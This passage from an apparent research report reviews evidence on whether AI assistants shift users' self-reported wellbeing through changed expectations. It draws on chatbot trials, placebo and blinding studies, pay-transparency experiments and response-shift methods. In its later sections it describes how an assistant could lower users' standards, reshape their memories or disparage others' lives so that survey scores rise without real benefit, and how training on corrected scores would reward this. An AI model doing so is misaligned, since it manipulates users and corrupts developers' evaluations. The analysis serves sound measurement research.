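Ibrahim and colleagues think the flattering chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People who used the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. With the flattering version the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the loss of satisfaction. Under the simple rule for life satisfaction, expectations rose while circumstances stayed the same, so the answer fell. This is the opposite of what assistant Q did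 to its users.

The evidence has limits. Before the study began, the researchers classed satisfaction with social interactions as an exploratory outcome. Time spent with others was self-reported, and people can spend the same amount of time together but get less out of it. The group without AI completed only the first and last surveys, so there was no comparison group for the weekly answers about social life.

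The same trial tested whether flattery would still make people think themselves better than average after three weeks, as it had within minutes in the shorter experiments. It found no significant effect (0.06 SD). There was weak evidence that participants rated themselves above particular people in their lives, but this could well have been chance. The effect on self-image may wear off, or it may depend on the subject of the conversation. An effect measured right after a chat may therefore not build up over weeks.

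### What a zero can hide

A survey records the sum of the effect on people's lives and the effect on how they report them. Different pairs of effects can give the same result:

| Effect on people's lives | Effect on how they report them | What the survey records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.10 SD | +0.10 SD | 0 |
| +0.10 SD | −0.10 SD | 0 |

In the second row, the assistant made people's lives worse by a tenth of a standard deviation, but its conversations also led them to rate their lives more generously by the same amount, so the trial would report no effect.

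Kirk's result can be read this way. The interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD. If the friendly versions made people's reports 0.10 SD more generous than the cold versions did, the friendly versions' real effect relative to the cold ones was between −0.15 and −0.05 SD. The data fit that about as well as they fit no real effect and no difference in how generously people reported.

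The trials count against the simple claim that a month of use easily inflates wellbeing scores. If the friendly versions inflated scores more than the cold versions did, they must also have done more real harm, about equal in size to the extra inflation. That is possible but hard to believe, because the two effects would have to match closely on several questionnaires that measure different things, and in trials with different designs. The match would not have to be exact, since a difference of 0.05 SD either way would be too small to notice.

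The two effects are more likely to cancel out if the same conversations cause both. If an assistant tells Helen to be patient, she may keep waiting for a man who is making her unhappy, which makes her life worse. She may also learn to expect less, which raises her wellbeing score. The more she follows the advice, the larger both effects become. The trials can't rule this out because they measured only the combined effect.

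The choice of questionnaires also limits what these trials show. Three of Kirk's four scales ask about recent moods, symptoms and loneliness, and the fourth asks how many relatives and friends a person is in touch with. A change in standards can alter those answers less than it can alter a life evaluation, which none of the four scales asks for. Luettgau's questionnaires included a set from the UK's Office for National Statistics that does ask about life satisfaction, but the analysis combined it with all the other measures into one score. These trials therefore tested least the kind of question most exposed to the reporting route. Kirk's participants also spent only five to ten minutes a day with a chatbot the researchers had picked, whereas most evenings Helen uses one she chose herself.

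## Experiments outside AI: information and expectations alone move self-reports

The chatbot trials measured the two routes together, so they don't show how large the effect of the reporting route can be by itself. Researchers in medicine, economics and psychology have come closer to isolating it. They changed what people knew or expected, without changing their treatment or salary or tampering with the questionnaires, and then asked them how they were.

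### Why a blinded interviewer doesn't help

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor the person who measures the result knows who is taking the drug and who is taking a dummy pill. Trialists call this blinding. When the result is the patient's own account of her pain, blinding the person who writes it down achieves little.

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, publishes a tool called RoB 2 ("risk of bias") for judging how far to trust a trial's result. To check how the trial measured its outcome, Cochrane's guidance (2019) has reviewers ask whether the person who assessed the outcome knew which treatment the patient had, whether that knowledge could have influenced the assessment, and whether it probably did. For a self-reported outcome, the assessor is the patient, even if the questions are read out by an interviewer who doesn't know which treatment the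 patient had. Under this rule, Helen was the assessor of her own wellbeing, not the polling firm.

A result isn't automatically at high risk of bias because participants knew which treatment they received. *RoB 2*, the paper that introduced the tool, reports that this point confused users of the previous version. Under the new rules, a result raises "some concerns" if that knowledge could have influenced the answers but probably didn't, and is at high risk if it probably did. The guidance gives symptom reports in homeopathy trials as an example of high risk, because patients often hold strong beliefs about the treatment.

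### What a dummy treatment does to the answers

Patients tend to improve with time, so measuring a placebo's effect requires a comparison with no treatment. *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions* (Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2010) pooled 202 trials, covering 60 conditions, that randomly assigned patients to a placebo or no treatment. The placebo was typically a lactose pill, a switched-off machine, or a neutral conversation with the person giving the treatment.

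In 158 of the trials the outcome was a score on a scale. The effect of the placebo depended on who supplied the score:

| Source of the score | Improvement from placebo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | 0.26 SD | 0.19 to 0.32 |
| An observer who needs the patient's cooperation | 0.26 SD | 0.12 to 0.41 |
| An observer who doesn't | 0.12 SD | −0.05 to 0.29 |
| A laboratory | −0.16 SD | −0.30 to −0.01 |

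A depression scale that a clinician completes after talking to the patient belongs in the second row, and an assessment of swelling belongs in the third. Using an observer did not change the placebo effect when the observer relied on the patient.

Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche say they can't easily tell a true placebo effect from biased reporting, since polite patients may give the answer they think is expected. They cite a review of laboratory pain studies that attributed at least part of the placebo effect to such reporting. Bias in the other direction is also possible. In 13 acupuncture trials, patients who received no treatment took more painkillers than those who received sham acupuncture, which would make the sham look less effective than it was.

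Patients' beliefs seem to have mattered. In 23 trials, researchers told patients that they would get one of two active treatments or no treatment, without mentioning the placebo. The placebo effect was 0.39 SD in these trials and 0.19 SD in the others. This difference was statistically reliable only when the analysis included four German acupuncture trials with unusually large effects.

The review is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. Only 16 of the 202 trials had a low risk of bias, and small trials tended to report larger effects. In the 44 trials with a yes-or-no outcome, the effect was equally small whether patients or observers reported it. Depression and anxiety are the conditions closest to what a wellbeing survey measures. The effects on them were 0.25 and 0.16 SD, but both confidence intervals included zero. *Contextual effects* converts the average effect on pain, 0.28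 SD, into about five points on a scale from 0 to 100, which the average patient probably wouldn't notice.

### Does it matter whether patients know?

If expectations inflate patients' reports, trials should find larger benefits when patients know which treatment they are getting than when they don't. The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), tested this using 142 meta-analyses (pooled analyses of trials on the same question) covering 1,153 trials. Each meta-analysis included both blinded and unblinded trials.

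They compared the two kinds of trial within each meta-analysis by dividing the unblinded trials' odds ratio by the blinded trials' odds ratio. For example, a drug might halve the odds of a bad outcome in blinded trials, an odds ratio of 0.50. If the odds ratio in unblinded trials is 0.40, the "ratio of odds ratios" is 0.80, and the drug looks better in the unblinded trials. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

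For outcomes that patients reported, the ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.34. For subjective outcomes that observers reported, it was 1.01, and there was no clear sign that more subjective outcomes were more biased. Moustgaard and colleagues found no evidence of an average difference. They suggested that blinding may matter less than doctors believe, or that the method may have missed its effect. Trials that blind their patients differ from others in many ways, and published reports are often vague about who was blinded. They advised trialists to keep blinding.

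The estimate for patients' own reports is imprecise. Under the standard conversion to standard deviations (multiplying the natural logarithm by 0.55), the odds ratio of 0.91 is an exaggeration of 0.05 SD, and its interval runs from an exaggeration of 0.27 SD to an understatement of 0.16 SD. The data are therefore consistent with no bias, but also with a bias as large as the whole placebo effect on patients' scores. The estimate for observers is much more precise, at roughly 0.09 SD either way.

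Anand, Norrie and colleagues (2020) argued in *Fool's gold*, published in the same journal on the same day as the study, that blinding can complicate a trial needlessly or produce results that no longer answer the clinical question. A reader responding to the study in the BMJ favoured studying treatments under everyday conditions, but accepted that this can't formally separate a treatment's specific effects from other effects.

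Other researchers pooled the many studies of blinding, with these results for patients:

| Review | Ratio of odds ratios | Approximate exaggeration without blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Moustgaard and colleagues, patient-reported outcomes | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) | 0.05 SD |
| Pitre and colleagues, yes-or-no outcomes of all kinds | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96) | 0.09 SD |
| Wang and colleagues, patient-reported outcomes | 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48) | 0.56 SD |

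Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, rated the certainty of their evidence as low because hardly any of the underlying studies had properly accounted for other differences between trials. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, were more confident and called the overestimate of effects substantial.

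The 0.56 SD figure seems to come from a single earlier study. *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014) reported the same 0.56 SD, with an almost identical interval. It covered 12 unusual trials that randomly assigned patients to either a blinded part or an otherwise similar part without blinding. This is a much fairer comparison than MetaBLIND's, since the two groups differed only by chance. But most of the 12 trials tested acupuncture, which people tend to have opinions about. These studies suggest that patients who know what they are getting, and believe in it, can exaggerate its benefit by half a standard deviation. The average bias across medicine as a whole is probably far smaller, and nobody has measured it well.

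Knowing which treatment they are getting can also affect whether patients stay in a trial. In the 2014 study, patients in the comparison group were about 1.8 times as likely to drop out when they knew they were not getting the treatment.

### Learning what colleagues earn

Economists have a cleaner case, because salaries can be looked up. In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee*, a Californian newspaper, put the pay of the state's public employees on a searchable website. Card, Mas and colleagues (*Inequality at Work*, 2012) e-mailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses to ask whether they knew about the site. Three to ten days later, the researchers sent all staff a survey about their jobs.

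Their model writes satisfaction as S = u(w) + v(w − m), where w is a worker's own pay and m is what she believes her colleagues earn. The first term is the value of the money, and the second is how she feels about the comparison. Suppose that before the e-mail she assumes her colleagues earn about the same as she does, so the second term is zero. If she then learns that they earn more, the second term turns negative and her satisfaction falls, although her pay hasn't changed. The rule for assistants P and Q had the same form.

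The e-mail raised the share of staff who had used the website from 19% to almost half. Among the 6,411 respondents whose pay the researchers could check, satisfaction with pay and work fell by 0.1 SD for those earning less than the median for their department and type of job. They were also 4.3 percentage points more likely to say they would very probably look for a new job, an increase of about a fifth. The effects were concentrated in the lowest-paid quarter. People above the median did not become more satisfied.

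The effect was presumably larger than 0.1 SD among people who looked up the salaries, since many recipients ignored the e-mail. If the whole effect came from the additional 28% who visited the site, it would be about 0.36 SD for them. Card and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper bound for staff in general, because the people who looked may have cared most about relative pay.

An e-mail from researchers about "pay inequality" could by itself have made people's answers more negative. To check, the researchers sent other staff at one campus a message with nearly the same wording and a link to the pay of top administrators only. This message had no noticeable effect on low-paid staff's answers. Both e-mails lowered the survey response rate slightly, by similar amounts, so a difference in who replied doesn't explain the result either.

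Over all staff, the change in satisfaction was too small to distinguish from zero, so a survey that reported only the average would have missed the effect. When the researchers checked staff directories more than two years later, people who had said they were very likely to look for a job were much more likely to have left. This suggests that the answers reflected more than a change in how people filled in the form. The e-mail itself may have caused some low-paid staff to leave, but that estimate is too imprecise to tell. Some of these people may really have felt worse at work, even though their office and pay had not changed.

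Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, studied the same thing in a whole country. Norwegians' tax records had long been public, but in 2001 it became easy to look up other people's incomes online. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, he estimates that this widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

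This evidence comes closest to the life evaluation question that developers would ask, and it comes from ordinary surveys that ran for decades. But the change reached the whole country at once, so the estimate depends on comparisons between groups and years rather than on random assignment. It may also have changed more than beliefs, because a poor man's neighbours could look him up too and may have treated him differently afterwards. A wider gap in happiness also doesn't show whether the rich became happier or the poor less happy.

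### An equation for momentary happiness

Expectations also affect how people feel from minute to minute. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people choose repeatedly between a certain sum of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. Every few rounds the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. The researchers fitted their ratings with this equation:

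Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

The sums run over all rounds j up to the present round t. CR is the guaranteed amount, if the player took it. EV is the gamble's expected value, the average of its two possible results, if she gambled. RPE, the reward prediction error, measures her surprise as what she won minus what she expected. The weights w set how much each term counts, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes older rounds count less.

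Suppose two players each win £10 on a gamble with even odds. Ana would otherwise have won £6, so she expected £8 on average and her surprise is £2. Ben would otherwise have lost £6, so he expected £2 and his surprise is £8. If each pound expected adds 0.5 points of happiness and each pound of surprise adds 1 (invented weights), the round adds 0.5 × 8 + 2 = 6 points to Ana's happiness and 0.5 × 2 + 8 = 9 points to Ben's, although they won the same amount.

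A gamble with result R contributes w₃R − (w₃ − w₂)EV to happiness. If the weight on surprise (w₃) is larger than the weight on expectation (w₂), as it was in the experiment, a higher expectation makes a given result bring less happiness. The weight on expectation is still positive, because looking forward to something is pleasant. Someone who expects little therefore has less pleasure while waiting, but the extra pleasure after the result more than makes up for it.

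Recent expectations and surprises explained people's ratings better than their total winnings did. The pattern held for 18,420 people who played a similar game on their phones for points. But the players knew the true odds, so their expectations were accurate, and the experiment doesn't show that a mistaken expectation planted by someone else would have the same effect. The effect also fades quickly. With γ at 0.6 (again invented), Ben's lead of three points shrinks to about 0.2 after five more rounds.

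### Learning the words for distress

Answers on symptom scales depend on people noticing a feeling and judging that the question covers it. Foulkes and Andrews (2023), in *Are mental health awareness efforts contributing to the rise in reported mental health problems?*, propose that campaigns and school lessons on mental health raise reported symptoms in two ways. Some people recognise a real problem they had overlooked, which makes their answers more accurate. Others start to interpret mild, ordinary distress as a disorder. They add that this label can make the distress worse. For example, a girl who decides she has anxiety may avoid situations that make her nervous and become more anxious as a result. They call this the prevalence inflation hypothesis and present it as something for researchers to test.

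On this account, the campaign first changes answers through the reporting route and later, for some people, through the wellbeing route.

School trials give mixed evidence. Harvey, White and colleagues (2023) compared about a thousand teenagers in Australia who had either their usual classes or lessons based on dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions. Straight after the course, those who took the therapy-based lessons reported more depression and anxiety, and worse relationships with their parents, than the others. Most of the differences had faded three months later, but the poorer relationships with parents remained.

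A much larger British trial found no such effect. Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022) tested mindfulness lessons on more than 8,000 pupils in 84 schools. After a year, pupils who had taken the lessons differed from those who hadn't by about 0.02 SD or less on risk of depression, behaviour and wellbeing, so on average the lessons did no measurable good or harm.

Neither trial was a direct test, because the lessons both taught skills and drew attention to feelings. The Australian pupils may have noticed more of their distress, or practising the skills may have upset them. A direct test would change only what pupils learn about symptoms, and would check their reports against something other than a questionnaire.

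### How far this carries over to an assistant

The blinding studies apply most directly to trials that compare an assistant with no assistant, because everyone knows which group they are in. In the trial of an AI for students' mental health, the gain in positive feelings could in principle come from expectation alone, since patients' knowledge of their treatment made a larger difference than that in the acupuncture trials. The blinding studies apply much less to people who use an assistant to draft e-mails, since they don't think of it as a treatment or particularly hope it will improve their mood.

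When a developer compares two versions of an assistant, it can avoid telling users which one they have. This removes any difference in what they expected at the start, but not the effects of the conversations that follow. A blinded drug trial can separate a pill's chemical effects from the effects of belief because the pill acts on the body whatever the patient believes. An assistant acts by talking, so a user who doesn't know whether she has version P or Q still hears, if she has Q, everything it tells her about how much to expect from life.

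The pay studies resemble a delayed independent survey more closely than anything in medicine does. People learned something, and several days later some of their answers had moved by a tenth of a standard deviation. But what they learned was true, specific and about money. An assistant's remarks about how other people live are vaguer and may be wrong, though it can repeat them every evening and fit them to the person. In the pay studies, unfavourable comparisons lowered satisfaction among the low-paid staff, while favourable ones had no effect on the rest. If that holds for conversations, an assistant would lower a user's satisfaction by making others' lives look better more easily than it would raise it by telling her how well she is doing. The fall in satisfaction with friends among users of the flattering chatbot fits this pattern. Helen's case is the opposite, because her assistant gave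 her reasons to discount her friends' marriages, which none of the pay studies tested.

Rutledge's equation applies mainly to momentary mood. If an assistant tells a user in the morning not to hope for much from a job interview, that could lift her mood when the interview goes tolerably. A prompt on her phone that afternoon asking how she feels would detect the lift, but a survey three weeks later probably wouldn't. A hedonist would count the extra pleasure as a real gain in wellbeing.

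The awareness hypothesis concerns helping people find words for their feelings, which assistants already do. In a school lesson, thirty pupils hear the same thing, and most of them have no problem to relabel. An assistant usually hears about distress because the user brought it up, so its choice of words could matter more, for better or worse. Those words could also hide symptoms instead of inflating them. A depressed man who has come to see his lack of interest in things as the normal result of a busy month may answer "not at all" to the PHQ-9 question about it, and his score would improve even though he needed help as much as before.

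## Measurement research: tests for a change in how people answer

Two men can give the same answer on a questionnaire when one has recovered his interest in things and the other is still depressed but blames his lack of interest on a busy month. Since the 1970s researchers have tried to tell such people apart, at first in studies of workplaces and training courses and later mostly in medicine. They look for response shifts, such as Tom's new use of the 0-to-10 scale.

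### Three ways for an answer to change its meaning

In 1976 the organisational researcher Robert Golembiewski and his colleagues pointed out that a score can move without any real change in what it measures. People may stretch or squeeze the intervals of the scale, or come to understand the subject of the question differently.

George Howard's team ran into the same problem in 1979 while evaluating a US Air Force workshop meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they said the workshop had helped them. According to Nimon and Allen's *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (2007), they had changed their minds about how dogmatic they were before it. The workshop had probably taught them to recognise dogmatism in themselves. Howard's team called this a response shift.

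Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz combined these ideas in 1999 and described three forms. The medical examples below follow *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021).

| Form | Example from medicine | How an assistant might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| New standards ("recalibration") | A man rates his back pain 5 out of 10. After the far worse pain of a kidney stone, he rates the same back pain 3. | It tells Tom that most people rate their lives 7 or 8. |
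| New priorities ("reprioritisation") | After a car crash leaves a woman disabled, friendships count for more in her quality of life than physical fitness. | It persuades a user that peace of mind matters more than a career. |
| New understanding ("reconceptualisation") | After a depression, a man counts exhaustion as part of his mental health. | It teaches a user to count ordinary worry as a symptom. |

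Vanier and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which response shift occurs whenever a change in the thing being measured does not fully explain the change in scores. Researchers using it must say what the scale is supposed to measure. Helen's rise from 5 to 7 may be mostly response shift if the question is meant to measure how her life is going, but not if it is meant to measure how she judges her life.

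### Rating the past again

Howard's remedy was the then-test. After a course, participants rate themselves as they are now, and then as they were before it. Because they make both ratings after the course, they should apply the same standards to each.

Suppose a manager rates her listening skills 7 out of 10 both before and after a course. Asked after the course to rate her earlier self again, she says 5. These three ratings fit two explanations equally well. She may have overrated herself at first, in which case she has improved by 2 points by her present standards. Or the course may have done nothing for her listening, and she lowered the earlier rating because she assumes that courses work, so she must have started below 7. She may also have lowered it to please the trainer or to feel that her time was well spent.

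Howard's team looked for evidence beyond the self-ratings. In one study, students on a semester-long course in helping skills interviewed volunteer clients before and after it, and judges rated the interviews. The judges' ratings and the then-test both showed improvement, but the ordinary before-and-after comparison showed none overall. When asked, the students recalled their original ratings almost exactly, so forgetting did not explain why their then-test ratings differed. In another study, the researchers randomly assigned women to training in skills such as assertiveness or to a control group. Only the trained women rated their past selves differently the second time. The gains from the then-test also matched changes in the women's recorded responses to eight test situations better than the ordinary before-and-after gains did.

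This is good evidence for skills that a judge can observe. But both courses worked, and a participant who merely assumed she had improved would have been right. So the studies could not show what the then-test does when people wrongly believe that something has helped them.

Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, list accurate recall among the test's assumptions. An assistant that has talked with someone about her life for weeks may have influenced her recall as well as her standards. Suppose that nothing about Helen's life or feelings changed between March and the end of April, and only her standards fell. The polling firm asks her to rate March again:

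| How Helen now thinks about March | Her new rating of March | Gain according to the then-test |
|---|---|---|
| She remembers it accurately and applies her new, lower standards | 7 | 0 |
| She remembers having answered 5 and repeats it | 5 | +2 |
| She accepts the assistant's story that she was at her lowest then and has grown since | 4 | +3 |

The then-test is right in the top row, where it detects the lower standards that an ordinary comparison would miss. In the bottom row, it is further from the truth than the ordinary gain of 2. The firm sees only the ratings, and it would get the same 4 from a woman who really had been miserable in March.

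### Comparing scores with memories

Some household surveys ask people every year how satisfied they are with their lives and whether they are more or less satisfied than a year ago. The economist Caspar Kaiser has used these remembered comparisons to test whether people still use the scale in the same way. If a man answers 6 in both years but says he is more satisfied now, either his memory is wrong or a 6 now means greater satisfaction than it did a year ago.

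People's memories are a doubtful guide to their past satisfaction. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik (2022) compared the satisfaction that people in Britain, France and Germany had reported with what they later remembered. On average, people understated how happy they had been and so overstated their improvement. Happy people exaggerated how much things had improved, and unhappy people exaggerated how much they had got worse.

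If present happiness affects memory in this way, an assistant that raises a user's answer today, however it does so, will also tend to make her remember the past as worse. A developer who treated her sense of progress as confirming the higher score would count the same influence twice.

### Looking for items that drift apart

Statistical models avoid memory altogether, but they need a questionnaire with several items. They treat each answer as partly the result of an underlying quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as wellbeing or depression:

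answer to item j = aⱼ + bⱼ × W + noise

W is a person's wellbeing, aⱼ is the level at which people tend to answer item j for a given W, and bⱼ is how strongly the item depends on W. Researchers estimate aⱼ and bⱼ before and after a treatment. If aⱼ changes, people with the same wellbeing now answer the item differently, which suggests that their standards have changed. A change in the size of bⱼ suggests that their priorities have changed. If bⱼ drops to zero or rises from zero, people may have a new understanding of wellbeing.

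Suppose a scale has five items that all depend on W equally, with b = 1. After a month of conversations, four items have risen by 0.3 points and the fifth, about how close one's life is to one's ideal, has risen by 1.3. Under the model, this means that wellbeing rose by 0.3 and that people now judge the fifth item by a standard one point more lenient.

Now suppose the standards for all five items have loosened by 1 point, so that every answer rises by 1.3. Raising every a by 1 predicts exactly the same answers as raising W by 1, so the model attributes the whole 1.3 to better wellbeing, and a larger sample cannot correct this. This is why Sébille and colleagues say that such models assume response shift in only a minority of the items.

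Helen's assistant gave her a new account of her whole life, which could well shift her answers to every item of a life satisfaction scale together. The model would be better at detecting a narrower influence, such as an assistant that had only changed what a user counts as a good night's sleep. It could not detect any influence on a single 0-to-10 question about life satisfaction, because there would be no other items to compare it with.

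The models can also produce false positives. Sébille and colleagues give the example of patients whose worst pain falls while their general pain hardly changes. The patients may have got used to pain, which would be a response shift, or taken a painkiller that works only on acute pain.

A further assumption is that most people shift in the same direction, which is plausible for patients who have all had the same operation. But an assistant holds a different conversation with every user. It might lower one person's expectations and raise another's, and a model of the whole group would then show little change.

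### Rating fictional people

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of invented people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. A firm might ask Helen in March and again in April how satisfied she thinks this woman is: "Anna has a steady job and two close friends. She often argues with her sister and sleeps badly." Anna's life is the same both times, so if Helen rates it 5 in March and 7 in April, her use of the scale has moved by 2 points. The firm can subtract those 2 points from the rise in her rating of her own satisfaction.

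Vignettes would work well for Tom, who learned only that other people give higher numbers and would presumably rate Anna higher too. They would work only partly for Helen. If the assistant taught her that long uncertainty is a normal stage of any relationship, she may be equally lenient when rating a fictional woman waiting for a reply. But it also told her that she is more patient than most people, which gives her no reason to rate Anna differently. The method assumes that people judge the characters as they judge themselves, and this is likely to be untrue after private conversations about one person's life. Sébille and colleagues add that ratings may change for irrelevant reasons when a vignette describes something outside the respondent's experience.

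Researchers can also ask people whether their standards have changed. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 studies that did so, mostly through interviews with patients. In one, 15 of 28 stem cell transplant recipients had changed their idea of a good quality of life, and some called their own good "for their age". In another, men treated for prostate cancer readily reported sexual and urinary problems when asked, but left them out when rating their health because they didn't think of them as health problems.

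Patients could often describe new priorities, but many struggled to say whether their definition of a good life had changed, even though they could compare their views before and after a serious illness. A user whose standards drifted over weeks of friendly conversation has no such event to look back to, and people in the short experiments tended to think flattering chatbots were objective.

### How often researchers find a shift

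*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, nearly all of people with a medical condition. Of these, 130 found at least one response shift, but a single study may run dozens of tests, and only 793 of the 4,868 tests (16%) found a shift.

Changes in standards were typically 0.2 to 0.3 SD, while changes in priorities or understanding rarely exceeded 0.15 SD. The estimates from statistical models are probably too high, because the review could mostly calculate sizes only where a model had detected a shift. The then-test's typical size of 0.22 SD includes many results that did not count as shifts, but it also includes any errors people made in recalling their past.

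Even a shift of 0.1 SD would be enough to hide the small effects that the chatbot trials were looking for. But the medical figures are a poor forecast of what an assistant would do, because patients recovering from cancer or a stroke have more reason to rethink their standards than someone who chats for ten minutes a day.

### Psychotherapy, medication and the direction of the error

The most relevant evidence compares psychotherapy with medication. In *Response shifts in mental health interventions* (2013), Marjolein Fokkema and her colleagues reanalysed data from 155 patients in an American trial of treatments for depression. The patients had filled in the Beck Depression Inventory, a symptom scale, before and after treatment.

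At the same level of depression, patients' item scores were higher after treatment than before it. The errors in their answers were also smaller, and the aspects of depression that the scale measures were more closely related. Fokkema's team concluded that patients had become better at assessing their own symptoms. To use invented numbers, a patient whose depression actually fell from 30 points to 15 might score 18 after treatment because she now noticed symptoms she used to overlook. The trial would then measure an improvement of 12 points instead of 15.

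The shift was more apparent among patients who had psychotherapy than among those who had medication, so comparing scores alone would have hidden more of the psychotherapy patients' improvement. This makes sense because therapists deliberately work on how patients interpret their experiences, which an assistant can also do in conversation.

The evidence for a difference between talking and medicine is still thin. The trial was small, with 155 patients spread over several treatments. Across all of Sawatzky and colleagues' review, changes in standards were about as large after psychological treatments (0.23 SD) as after medical ones (0.22 SD), and tests found shifts less often after psychological treatments (11% against 21%). The review combines different illnesses, questionnaires and methods, so the single trial is a cleaner comparison, but the review's figures don't suggest that conversation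 always has the larger effect.

Other studies disagree about the direction of the error. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* (Bulteau, Sauvaget and colleagues, 2019) describes an analysis of 1,025 depressed adults that also found hidden improvement, and another of 320 adolescents that found the reverse. *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* (Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2021) uses data from four trials, including one of online therapy for people with diabetes and depressive symptoms and a combined pair of trials of online therapy for insomnia. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation* (Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues, 2019) follows psychiatric outpatients, and *Measurement Invariant but Non-Normal Treatment Responses in Guided Internet Psychotherapies* (Rosenström, Ritola and colleagues, 2021) uses the records of a Finnish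 internet therapy service.

| People studied | What response shift did to the measured improvement |
|---|---|
| 155 adults with depression (Fokkema's team) | Hid part of it, especially after psychotherapy |
| 1,025 adults with depression | Hid part of it |
| 320 adolescents | Exaggerated it |
| 163 adults with insomnia (Verdam and colleagues) | Exaggerated it slightly: 1.92 SD, or 1.75 after correction |
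| 146 adults with diabetes and depressive symptoms (Verdam and colleagues) | Hid a little of it: 1.51 SD, or 1.58 after correction |
| 206 psychiatric outpatients (Carlier and colleagues) | No change in standards, but some items changed in meaning or weight |
| 6,140 patients with depression or anxiety (Rosenström and colleagues) | Scores kept their meaning |

In their trial of group therapy for cancer survivors, Verdam and colleagues expected shifts only among treated patients but also found some in the comparison groups. Faith became more important to a sense of personal meaning for those in therapy and less important for those who weren't. These shifts had a negligible effect on the trial's result.

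They also regard the corrections in the other trials as marginal, which is true for therapies that improve symptoms by more than 1.5 SD. But the correction of 0.17 SD in the insomnia data would swamp the differences between chatbots in most of the longer trials. It also rests on a single item. After therapy, patients reported less "difficulty staying asleep" than their other answers predicted, and the model classifies this as a change in the standard they used to answer. But the therapy included restricting the time patients spent in bed, so they may have slept through the night more often. That would be a real improvement in one symptom, as it was for the patients whose painkiller worked only on acute pain.

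Rosenström and colleagues' result is the most reassuring in the table, because it has by far the largest sample and people received the therapy over the internet. But the test compares items with one another, so it would have missed a loosening of standards that affected every item equally.

Having a professional rate patients, instead of patients rating themselves, doesn't guarantee a fixed standard. *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment* found that, among adolescents in hospital, the way items on the clinicians' rating scale grouped together changed over the first weeks of treatment. The adolescents' own questionnaire kept the same broad structure, although the weight of its items changed.

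The error can go in either direction, so a developer can't apply a correction from the medical literature to an assistant's survey scores.

### Training on corrected scores

A developer could still build these tests into a randomised trial. If users of one version started to rate the same fictional people more generously than users of another, that would be a warning that the version had loosened their standards. The tests would work best when the influence changes how a user judges everyone, and worst when it changes only how she sees herself.

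The tests become less reliable if the developer also uses them to select versions by score. Suppose it ranks versions by the then-test gain, which is the present answer minus the new rating of the past. Users of assistant P, whose circumstances improved by 0.4, answer 6.4 now and rate their past 6.0, a gain of 0.4. Another version leaves its users' circumstances unchanged but convinces them that they were doing badly before they used it. They answer 6.0 now and rate their past 5.0, so this version ranks higher, with a gain of 1.0.

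Correcting by vignettes has the same flaw. The corrected score is the user's rating of her own life minus any rise in her ratings of the fictional people, so a version of the assistant can get a higher score by making other people's lives look worse. Helen's assistant did something close to this when it told her that her friends had rushed into marriage. Neither trick would affect ratings that users gave before their first conversation.

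## Surveys of other people, or at other times

An answer Helen gives before her first conversation can't show whether the assistant has helped her. A developer who still wants a human judgement can record her standards before she starts, ask her after some time away from the assistant, or ask somebody else.

### Writing down a good year in advance

Before she first uses the assistant, the user writes down her goals and what a good year would look like. A year later, someone scores the year against that description. Mental health services have used a similar method, goal attainment scaling, since the late 1960s. For each goal, the patient and clinician describe the result they expect, two better results and two worse ones. After treatment, someone scores the outcome on a scale from −2 to +2.

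Suppose Helen writes in March that she wants a partner who replies within a day, seven hours' sleep on most nights, and dinner with her friends every week. At the end of April the man she is seeing still takes two days to reply, she sleeps as badly as before, and she has been to dinner with her friends twice. She has missed all three goals, but her answer to the life satisfaction question has risen from 5 to 7.

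*The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (2019) defines wellbeing as a match between a person's actual life and her ideal one. Once Helen has written down her ideal, the assistant can't improve the match by changing the ideal, but it can still change how she describes her actual life. If one of her goals had been to "feel close to my friends", she would have to decide in April how close she felt, and the assistant could sway that decision. Anyone can count dinners, but a list of only countable things leaves out much of what people want from a year.

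An assistant can also influence the list of goals itself. Some people will ask a chatbot to help them write their goals, and people who have used an assistant for two years may already have adopted its standards. Anthropic's survey in March, for instance, questioned people who already used Claude. A developer comparing two new versions could reduce this problem by recording everyone's goals on the day it randomly assigns them to a version, so that earlier influence would be about the same in both groups.

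Scoring people against goals they wrote earlier makes no allowance for outgrowing those goals. Suppose a man writes that a good year means a promotion. By the summer he has noticed that managers at his firm work every weekend, and after talking it over with his assistant he turns the job down. He scores −2 on a goal he no longer has, and the score counts against the assistant that helped him think. Formal models that score a system by the standards of the user's initial self have the same fault. Training on such scores would make the problem worse, because an assistant could score higher by talking him into taking the promotion.

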